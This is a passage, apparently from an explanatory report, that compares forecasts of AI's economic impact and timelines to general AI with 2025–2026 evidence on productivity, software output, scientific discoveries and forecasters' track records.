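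The evidence behind all three inputs is out of date, though to different degrees, because AI systems have improved since it was collected. The 27% time saving is the average from two experiments with early chatbots, one on writing and one on customer support. Anthropic's own analysis of conversations with Claude finds a saving of about 90%, and *AI Economics* (2026) attributes almost the entire gap between the two headline estimates to the difference between these savings. But people bring Claude the tasks it is good at, so the 90% figure is weak evidence about the average task.

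The weakest input today is the 23% estimate for the share of tasks worth automating. It comes from research on computer vision, where a firm often had to pay for a custom system before it could automate anything. A general-purpose model needs much less setup. Some tasks still may not be worth automating, because saving a $40-an-hour paralegal five minutes is worth only $3.33, and checking the AI's draft can easily cost that much. But there is no good reason to think the share has stayed at 23%. The 19.9% figure reflects a judgement about what the language models of 2023 could help with, before agents could work on their own for hours.

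The table shows the results of changing these inputs one at a time and then together. A tenfold speed-up cuts labour costs by 90% and total costs by 51%.

| Assumption | Share of economy affected | Cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 15.4% | 0.7% |
| Tenfold speed-up on the same tasks | 4.6% | 51% | 2.3% |
| AI pays off for every task it could help with | 19.9% | 15.4% | 3.1% |
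| Both changes | 19.9% | 51% | 10% |
| Both, and AI can help with half the economy | 50% | 51% | 26% |

The last row works out at 2.3% a year, which would be an extraordinary decade for a rich country but is still far below explosive growth. The formula adds up one-off savings and has no term for research, so no plausible inputs can produce self-reinforcing growth. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same framework with newer studies and a wider range of occupations, and estimates a gain of only 1.5% by 2035.

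*Contra Acemoglu on AI* mainly objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves out new scientific discoveries, where the largest effects would be. It argues that even a modest change, such as more fields making advances with computation-heavy methods, could double the rate of productivity growth.

Acemoglu and the explosive-growth theorists disagree less about economics than one would think from their numbers. He told Fortune that huge productivity gains from automation would need "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and that he doubts it is near. Erdil and Besiroglu's case centres on the same condition. Acemoglu's 0.7% is therefore an estimate of the effect of AI like that of 2023 if firms used it sensibly. People often quote it as a forecast of what much broader AI would do, but it can't be used that way.

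### Slow diffusion

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, accepts that AI may change the economy as deeply as electricity did, but expects this to take decades. In their account, after a method is invented, someone has to turn it into products, people and firms have to adopt those products, and organisations then have to change how they work. Something different limits how fast each stage can go, and faster AI research directly speeds up only the first stage, invention.

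Narayanan and Kapoor's best precedent for slow adoption is electricity. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors, which took about 40 years. In medicine and other fields where errors are dangerous, regulation and the need for proof slow adoption further. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, by the blogger dkalish, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the whole framework of superintelligence, so they disagree with *AI 2027* about more than timing.

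AI differs from electricity in ways that could shorten the delay. It reaches users over existing networks, and it could do some of the reorganising itself, by training staff or writing the software that connects it to a firm's records. Revenue at AI companies has been growing about 3x a year, which would be surprising if customers weren't ready to use AI. But better software can't remove some obstacles, such as a hospital's liability rules. Cunningham and colleagues expect institutions to fall further behind the faster AI improves, so an acceleration might widen the gap between what AI can do and what the economy does with it.

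### What firms and developers report

The three accounts lead to different expectations for 2026.

| Account | What sets the pace | What to expect in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive growth | How much of all work AI can do without people | Possibly very little, until AI can do nearly everything |
| Small effect | The share of tasks affected and the saving on each | A productivity gain of under 0.1% a year |
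| Slow diffusion | How fast firms and institutions reorganise | Widespread use, with little effect yet on profits or output |

In the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten executives reported no effect of AI on productivity or employment. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this result, but it fits the other accounts almost as well. Acemoglu predicts gains too small for most firms to notice, and the explosive account does not require large effects while AI still needs people at every stage. The executives' expectations are more informative. On average, they expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which is more than eight times the yearly rate that Acemoglu expects. However, managers' hopes for a new technology are weak evidence of its eventual effects.

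Official output figures may also miss some of AI's benefits. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments that asked people how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots. The answers imply that chatbots are worth substantially more to users than AI companies earn from them, and GDP doesn't count that difference.

Software offers a better test, because AI is further along there and each stage of the work leaves a record. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, which avoids comparing adopters with people who were using AI privately. The figures below show activity after developers had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents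 that work alone.

| Stage of the work | Activity compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

The gains shrink at each stage because people still have to review the code and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so one is a poor replacement for the other. At that elasticity, if the two matter equally at some stage, even unlimited AI output would raise that stage's result by only 26% while human effort stayed the same.

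These figures also show that AI now saves more labour than Acemoglu assumed on individual tasks, but not yet on finished products. With 2.8 times as many commits, the labour behind each one falls by 64%, far more than the 27% he assumed. With 1.3 times as many releases, the labour behind each release falls by 23%, slightly less than he assumed.

AI's effect keeps shrinking after the software is released. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, but total use of apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of them. Either the extra apps aren't very good or people need time to find them, and the data don't show which. Demirer and colleagues cite a similar finding for books, where language models tripled the number of new releases on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell.

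This is strong evidence for bottlenecks, and so for the two more cautious accounts, but it doesn't show how long they will last. The 26% limit would disappear if AI learned to review code and choose what to build, which is the situation the explosive account describes. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit could be.

### Discoveries in three fields

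In METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush checked public records for a change in the pace of discoveries since January 2026. Counting everything that people and AI find between them avoids arguments about whether a particular AI result is impressive. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

Security researchers are finding flaws in software much faster. OpenSSL, which encrypts a large part of internet traffic, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. AI found at least 18 of those. The file-transfer program cURL disclosed 9 in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. Microsoft is disclosing vulnerabilities at about 2.5 times its 2025 rate, although it credits AI in only 1.3% of its entries.

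A severalfold rise within months suggests that AI doesn't always need decades to make a difference, and that a new tool can spread quickly where it fits into existing work and somebody will pay for it. Anthropic alone pledged up to $100 million in free use of its models for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. But the consequences have grown more slowly than the discoveries. In the first half of 2026, one database recorded 45% more known vulnerabilities than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers had exploited. Attacks can lag discovery by months or years, so that gap may close.

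Mathematics has probably accelerated too. Monthly submissions in combinatorics to the main online archive of papers nearly doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743, but more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) found that papers across the archive don't contain more theorems, figures or tables than before, and that errors in theorems haven't become rarer since 2022. Solved problems are better evidence, but there are few of them. METR counts three problems from well-known lists that AI helped settle in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, which a mathematician and Claude disproved in three or more dimensions. On one of those lists, mathematicians had previously settled just under two problems a year.

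The third field, algorithms, matters most for forecasts of an AI takeoff. METR tracked seven long-running efforts there and found no clear acceleration. The chess program Stockfish has kept gaining around 50 rating points a year since 2013. In the public contest to train a small language model quickly, AI is credited with five contributions, which account for a fairly small share of the progress.

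A machine can check the results in all three fields, so the split between narrow and broad capabilities doesn't explain why algorithms didn't speed up along with security. METR suggests other reasons. People may have spent more on finding vulnerabilities, or the problems may suit AI better. Some of the algorithms may also have little room left for improvement. For example, the best proven bound on the number of operations needed to multiply very large matrices has barely improved since 2010.

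Secrecy could account for much of the rest. A company has good reason to keep a better training method secret, but it usually has to disclose a security flaw so that others can fix it. METR's later finding that Anthropic's models are improving faster fits this explanation. On the public record alone, though, the results count against the idea that AI that is good at checkable work will quickly speed up all such work, and so against the early steps of the explosive account.

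### National productivity

National statistics pose the most direct challenge to Acemoglu's estimate. The Decoder reports that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson puts American productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, nearly double the 1.4% average of the past decade. He explains the timing with a "J-curve", in which firms that adopt a major technology first spend years restructuring and training staff, which lowers measured productivity, and see the gains later. He thinks the United States is now moving from the first phase to the second. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, had seen no sign of AI in the national figures, but changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision.

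If AI caused only a tenth of the extra 1.3 points, it added about 0.13% in one year, almost a quarter of the 0.55% that Acemoglu expects in ten. The comparison is rough, because Brynjolfsson's figure is for output per worker or hour and so includes the effect of extra capital, such as new data centres. Nobody has isolated AI's share, and one good year can have many causes. The J-curve itself describes slow diffusion, with the reorganisation finally starting to raise productivity. Growth of 2.7% does not support the explosive account, which depends on AI doing most of the work that firms still give to people.

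## Comparing researchers', forecasters' and sceptics' predictions with what happened

We can't yet tell from national statistics how much AI will change the economy, but we can now check many shorter-range forecasts about AI. Their accuracy is some guide to whose longer-range forecasts deserve weight. However, much of the apparent disagreement between forecasters comes from differences in the event being forecast, the conditions assumed and the wording of the question.

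### The forecasts side by side

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, inviting people who had recently published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The group ran its latest survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. Only 10% of the researchers invited to that survey replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts recruits from.

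The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The panel's dates in the table come from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, puts the central estimates of prediction markets in the 2030s. The July 2026 estimate on Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, falls in that range.

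| Who answered, and when | What has to happen | Condition | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 (1,714 answers) | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | No major disruption to science | 2047 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 (774 answers) | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | None stated | 2116 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 (1,580 in the whole survey) | Every task, as above | As above | 2042 |
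| AI researchers, December 2024 (1,580 in the whole survey) | Every occupation, as above | As above | 2098 |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 (about 1,900 forecasters) | The "first general AI system" | None stated | October 2032 |

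The median LEAP expert gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40% (80% × 50%). Based on the panel's other figures, the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until about 2057.

The definition is also demanding. The AI must beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. AI could change the world without meeting that standard. The same experts give a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity by 2040, including a 35% chance that it will matter at least as much as agriculture. So the panel's forecast of AGI in 2050 doesn't show that experts expect little from AI before then.

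Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults.

### All tasks or all occupations

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. But researchers surveyed in 2023 predicted that full automation of occupations would come 69 years after full automation of tasks. In the 2024 survey, the gap was 56 years. Respondents to both versions of the question were told to consider what would be feasible, not what firms would adopt, so slow adoption can't explain the gap.

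Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the 69-year gap between the answers to the tasks and occupations questions. They note that people who received the occupations question had first estimated dates for four jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and had named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case may have pushed their answers later. Only the tasks question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, but few people can have expected a disruption large enough to account for most of the gap. More likely, many respondents don't have a settled date and construct one from whatever the question brings to their attention.

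A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. The survey team asked half of the respondents in which year the chance of machines doing every task would reach 50%, and asked the other half how likely this was by particular years. The 50% date was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's.

"Researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" and "researchers expect it by 2116" are therefore both accurate reports of one survey. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the 2047 date, which came from the question about tasks, got far more attention. He pooled the answers to both versions of the question and got a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. His dates differ from the survey's partly because he used the median opinion instead of the average, a choice he has very little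 confidence in. His more useful advice is to report the spread of opinion. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

Researchers' answers about an intelligence explosion also depended on the question, so they can be cited as evenly divided on an explosion or as doubting it. The median researcher gave roughly even odds that the argument for an explosion is broadly correct. That argument is that AI doing nearly all research would speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. But the median researcher gave a 20% chance of a dramatic rise in the pace of progress within two years of machines being able to do every task.

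LEAP has had a similar problem. Its first survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary, the average expert thought that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario. This is different from a 23% chance of rapid progress, because an expert who is certain that the rapid scenario won't happen might still expect 23% of colleagues to choose it. A reader raised this point in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The institute had already agreed to correct a related error. It had reported the answers as the chances that each scenario would occur, when they concerned only which of the three would fit best.

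Researchers predict AGI much sooner when it is defined more loosely. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers that defined AGI as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. About 22% of respondents said it already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. The sample is too small to be strong evidence, but dates based on a definition that about a fifth of respondents consider already met can't be compared with LEAP's.

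### Todd's score for 18 months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compares forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that experts underestimated it too. Company leaders mostly expected slightly faster progress than occurred. He suggests that anything they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

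His main evidence comes from LEAP's questions, which he also answered as a panel member. He forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he expected 23% by the end of 2026. That was well above the average for any group on the panel, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

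Mathematics produced the largest errors. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a much bolder forecast from its experts, a median 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027.

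OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had predicted such a result in July 2025, and Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus and the researchers who predicted 2054 were probably wrong, but mathematicians may need several years to validate the proof.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors, and both probably apply to others. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about benchmark scores in percentage points, but low scores tend to grow by multiples, so going from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

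LEAP's forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon suggest that experts still expect the trend to slow. In April 2026 the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling time of seven months. At that pace the horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027, but the median expert's date for eight hours was 2030. Some experts may have read the eight-hour question as harder than it was, and medians of separate questions needn't be consistent with each other. If neither explains the gap, the panel was assuming a sharp slowdown that hadn't begun. METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

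### Does the choice of questions explain the result?

In October, Todd scored many forecasts that come due in December or later, which favours his conclusion. Suppose ten forecasts concern the end of 2026, and five will turn out too slow and five too fast. By October, progress may already have exceeded all five slow forecasts, but none of the fast ones has failed yet, because what they predicted could still happen in time. A scorer who counts only the clear results would find five forecasts that were too slow and none that were too fast.

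Todd forecast revenue of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026. He admits this may be too high, but nobody can count it as a miss before the year ends.

The questions in Todd's evidence are also not all independent tests. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's time horizon all measure mathematics or programming, so one unexpected advance in reasoning models could have pushed results above all three forecasts. Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he has an interest in showing that such arguments were too cautious, although he reports his own misses in detail.

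These problems weaken his conclusion but don't overturn it. The same pattern appears in the forecasts for the end of 2025, which have all come due. Most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by then, and the actual figure was 5.7%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also cites an earlier study by the institute, in which experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks. Todd did not help choose those questions.

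The best counterexample is AI Digest's public survey for 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI. The deadlines for all those questions had passed, so the survey avoids the bias in Todd's October count. However, its respondents were probably unusual. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the questions track something like the worldview of *AI 2027*, and people who answer such a survey for fun are likely to follow AI closely. Todd's "almost everyone" is therefore too broad. The evidence fits the narrower claim that people who didn't follow AI closely underestimated progress on tests, while some who did got 2025 about right.

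Medians hide differences of this kind. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. The institute plans to identify the panel's most accurate members. Their forecasts for later dates would be more useful than the median of a group that has often expected slower progress than occurred.

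### The record of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario with many specific numbers, which makes it easier to score than most forecasts. Its forecasters graded it themselves in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Todd cites their more recent estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. If that ratio stayed constant, an event that *AI 2027* placed in April 2027, two years after its publication, would happen between July 2027 and February 2028.

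That is an impressive record for a scenario that many readers considered extreme. Its revenue forecast was too low, at $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But the group graded its own predictions, and a single percentage for overall pace depends on which predictions are counted and how much weight each one gets.

The predictions scored so far come from the period before late 2026, for which *AI 2027* mostly extends existing trends. Someone who expected steady progress at the post-2024 rate would also have done well over those months. The record supports the forecasters' judgement about trends, but it doesn't yet test their more unusual claim that a feedback loop from automated research makes progress much faster after that period.

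The forecasters also did not consistently hold the view that the record now supports. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) moved their dates later, just before the faster progress of 2026. A reader who gives them credit for the scenario should also count this revision.

### A forecast of threefold acceleration

Before METR studied Anthropic, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters for METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025). The median expert gave a 20% chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

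The exact event is a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Progress that used to take a year would then take four months. To allow for reasoning models, METR defined two models as performing equally if an imagined panel of experts would judge them equally valuable economically, rather than by how well they predict text.

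METR's later estimate that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before doesn't settle this question. Two years at that rate would bring 3.8 years of progress at the old pace, less than the six that the question requires. But METR's baseline is March 2024 to October 2025, when progress was already faster than in the earlier years that the question uses. If Anthropic's pace had risen by about 90% in 2024, as the pace of Epoch AI's index did, and the slower rate went back to 2018, the company would now be moving at 1.9 × 1.9, or 3.6 times the pace of 2018 to 2024. Two years at that rate would bring 7.2 years of progress, enough to pass the threshold.

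That calculation is only an illustration, since it combines one company's index with another organisation's trend. The forecast also concerned AI progress generally and required the acceleration to last two years, whereas METR has measured about one year of it at Anthropic. The index measures performance on well-specified tasks, not economic value as judged by a panel. The evidence does not yet show whether the 20% or the 8% was wrong.

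Even when the question resolves, it will do little to rank the two groups. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The experts will score 0.64 and the superforecasters 0.85 if the acceleration happens, and 0.04 and 0.006 if it doesn't. The 0.03 difference in the second case, on one question, is almost no evidence of who understands AI better.

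METR asked the forecasters to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median probability of acceleration barely moved, to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. This removed most of their disagreement about acceleration, but they still disagreed about its consequences. The experts gave more than an 18% chance to each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, while the superforecasters gave less than 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates, but most of the gap remained. METR treats the results as suggestive only, because there were 18 participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

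Several people who work closely on these questions expected a smaller speed-up than METR reported. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026, according to Mowshowitz. In *METR Time Horizons*, a forecaster thought that AI companies would need models with six-month time horizons to double the pace of their research, and expected such models in early 2028. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes how its author changed his mind. He had expected slightly slower progress in 2026 than in 2025, then found that the 50% time horizon on large, easily checked programming tasks was about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, rather than the four times he had expected. Ajeya Cotra, who made the 2020 forecast from biological anchors and now works at METR, published predictions for 2026 on 14 January. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence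 (2026) that by the next month those about software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

These people had good information and expected AI to speed up research, so their errors are better evidence of surprisingly fast progress than errors by forecasters who knew less. Greenblatt's range may still be right, since METR's lower estimate, which is based on all developers' models, would put AI's own contribution at about 1.3x.

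### Forecasts that were too fast

Forecasts of fast progress should be judged by the same test, whether the event happened by the stated date. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that logs prominent predictions, had settled five of its 11 claims by September 2026, and four were misses. The table lists them alongside forecasts from Todd's review.

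| Forecast | Due | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes radiologists obsolete (Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher) | 2021 | It hadn't | Too fast |
| AI writes 90% of code (Dario Amodei, Anthropic) | 2025 | It didn't | Too fast |
| AI is smarter than any human (Elon Musk, xAI) | End of 2025 | It wasn't | Too fast |
| AI agents join the workforce (Sam Altman, OpenAI) | 2025 | A miss, in the ledger's judgement | Too fast |
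| AI wins gold at the mathematics olympiad | 2025 | Google DeepMind's system scored 35 out of 42 | Correct |
| AI assists with 4% of work tasks (most of the LEAP panel) | End of 2025 | 5.7% | Too slow |
| Largest AI company earns $38 billion a year (*AI 2027*) | September 2026 | About $65 billion | Too slow |
| FrontierMath score of 32% (Todd) | End of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
| OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year (superforecasters) | End of 2026 | $100 billion by July | Too slow |

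The website chooses the "loudest" predictions, and people rarely make headlines by forecasting what most others expect, so its one success in five is not a fair measure of optimists' accuracy. Todd's list is not a fair sample of forecasters in general either. Some claims are also too vague to score reliably. For example, firms did use AI agents in 2025, but whether agents "joined the workforce" depends on how the grader interprets the phrase.

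Todd's suggestion of six to 18 months is generous to company leaders, because it allows events to take three times as long as promised. It fits some of their claims well. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, so Amodei's prediction of 90% was early but close to what happened at his own company. The range doesn't fit Hinton's prediction, whose date passed five years ago, or Musk's, which leaves no obvious way to measure how close AI came.

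The errors in the table differ by subject. Optimists expected AI to replace workers or surpass people generally too soon, while forecasters of all kinds expected slower progress on tests and slower growth in AI companies' revenue than occurred. Todd also notes that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. A forecaster's record on economic effects therefore needs to be judged separately from their record on benchmarks, even if the latter is excellent. People who expected little economic change have done well so far. Revenue is the main exception, but it measures what customers pay for AI, not how much more they produce with it.

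### Information, incentives and distant dates

People at AI companies see models months before anyone else, so outside researchers may be forecasting from old evidence. But company staff also have reasons to expect fast progress whether or not it is coming. Many own shares, executives need investors to believe in growth, and people who expect little from AI are less likely to take the job. Critics have incentives too, since a writer known for doubting AI loses standing by conceding. None of this settles who is right, but it is a reason to prefer forecasts that were recorded, with a date and a number, before the result was known.

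In the Anthropic survey, the company's staff and the public seem to differ mainly about what AI will be able to do. More than half of the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their present work by 2030, compared with 5% of American workers. But in both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own job also expect more unemployment, and Sacher and colleagues found that this link was about equally strong in each. METR's experts and superforecasters, by contrast, disagreed most about the effects of AI's abilities. A company's inside information could help its staff predict what AI will be able to do, but it gives them little advantage in predicting the effects.

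Sceptics' predictions are harder to score because many of them, such as Acemoglu's ten-year estimate and Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow diffusion, can't be checked for years. Weak growth in 2026 is consistent with those predictions, but also with most forecasts of an explosion in the 2030s.

Forecasters do not always underestimate AI. Researchers in AI Impacts' later surveys gave later dates for 15 of the 18 milestones in its 2016 survey, which suggests that the 2016 group had been too optimistic about most of them. Anyone who had learned from that record to expect delays would have been badly wrong about 2023 to 2026, but a forecaster who now routinely moves predictions earlier to correct for this could expect progress too soon.

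The next long-range forecast to check is for 2027. The 2023 survey gave a 10% chance that machines would by then be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. If they can't, the result will barely favour a forecast of 1% over the researchers' 10%.

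## Weighing the charge that the forecasts are speculation

Nobody has a track record of forecasting intelligence explosions, because none has happened. A forecaster who accurately predicted benchmark scores and revenue may still be guessing about an intelligence explosion. Critics who call these forecasts speculation may mean that nothing comparable has happened before, that the inputs are guesses, that exact numbers hide how little forecasters know, that too many steps have to go right, or that the same data fit very different futures. These objections need different answers, and each applies more strongly to some parts of a forecast than to others.

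### No comparable cases

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the most systematic version of the charge in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a theory or a record of good forecasts. Car insurers use past accidents among similar drivers, which form a *reference class*. Astronomers can estimate the risk from huge asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency changes with size. Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable past cases or theory for human extinction caused by AI. The extinction of animal species, for example, is not evidence of whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

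Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried a range of comparisons anyway and got probabilities of extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Freitas Groff considers this a non-speculative case for concern. But the highest figure is nearly 1,700 times the lowest, so the answer depends largely on which comparison one picks, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint.

A good record of forecasting elections or benchmarks can't show whose estimate of a very rare event to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. Under the Brier score, each would have to make about a trillion forecasts before the other had a 95% chance of scoring better.

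One way around this is to forecast smaller losses. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI systems estimate the chance that AI will cause various disasters, starting with a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage. People could observe losses of that size and score the forecasts. But no theory connects small AI accidents to large ones the way physics connects small asteroid impacts to large ones. Accurate forecasts of small losses would therefore only weakly support the project's other estimates, such as a less than 5% chance that AI kills about a billion people by 2050.

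Narayanan and Kapoor limit their objection to forecasts of extinction. In the preface to a 2026 reissue, *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they write that quantified forecasts are good in general and that Narayanan advises the LEAP panel. Citing the essay against a forecast of automated programming therefore applies its argument beyond its intended scope. Such a forecast has a reference class, because the earlier years of METR's series show how well the trend up to each date predicted what came next. AI research has never run without people, and machines have never done nearly all the work in an economy. The objection is therefore stronger for forecasts of automated research than for those of automated programming, and strongest for forecasts of an automated economy.

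### Guesses and decimal points

The essay criticises one kind of capability forecast, which assumes that an AI would need about as much computation as a human brain. That criticism applies to Cotra's biological anchors model. Later models start from measured trends but still contain guesses about how much AI will speed up research.

In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, calls the speed of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking, because nobody knows what happens when researchers are plentiful and compute is scarce. He says progress could "fizzle out completely" or "go vertical". He still estimates when AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, giving a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. A range that wide fairly expresses ignorance, but it gives readers no reason to prefer his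 median of 2034 to one of 2044.

Some guesses in these forecasts matter little, because changing them barely moves the predicted date. The date does depend on others, such as the AI Futures Model's assumption that long tasks become progressively easier for AI.

Other critics object to the numbers themselves. The psychologist Steven Pinker dismissed Alexander's odds of human extinction as "moods with decimal points", as Robbins (2026) recounts in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, quoted in The Irish Times article *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), writes that such predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". One group of nine forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. In another study, 89 superforecasters and other experts put the chance of extinction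 by AI within this century at 0.38%. The two forecasts cover different events and deadlines, so not all of the gap is disagreement. Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, a judgment she could not make if the numbers contained no information.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that people who call a risk "negligible" are also making a forecast, but a vaguer one. Hickman worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, so she had a stake in forecasting, but her argument holds up. In one of her examples, a person puts the risk from AI at one in a million and would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The person gives that attack a 1% chance. These figures contradict each other, which Hickman doesn't mention. The attack alone contributes 1% of one in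 a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the total risk the person started with. Nobody could have caught that mistake if the person had said only "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worried". Consistent numbers can still be wrong, and forecasters shouldn't give a second digit they can't defend.

### Many steps

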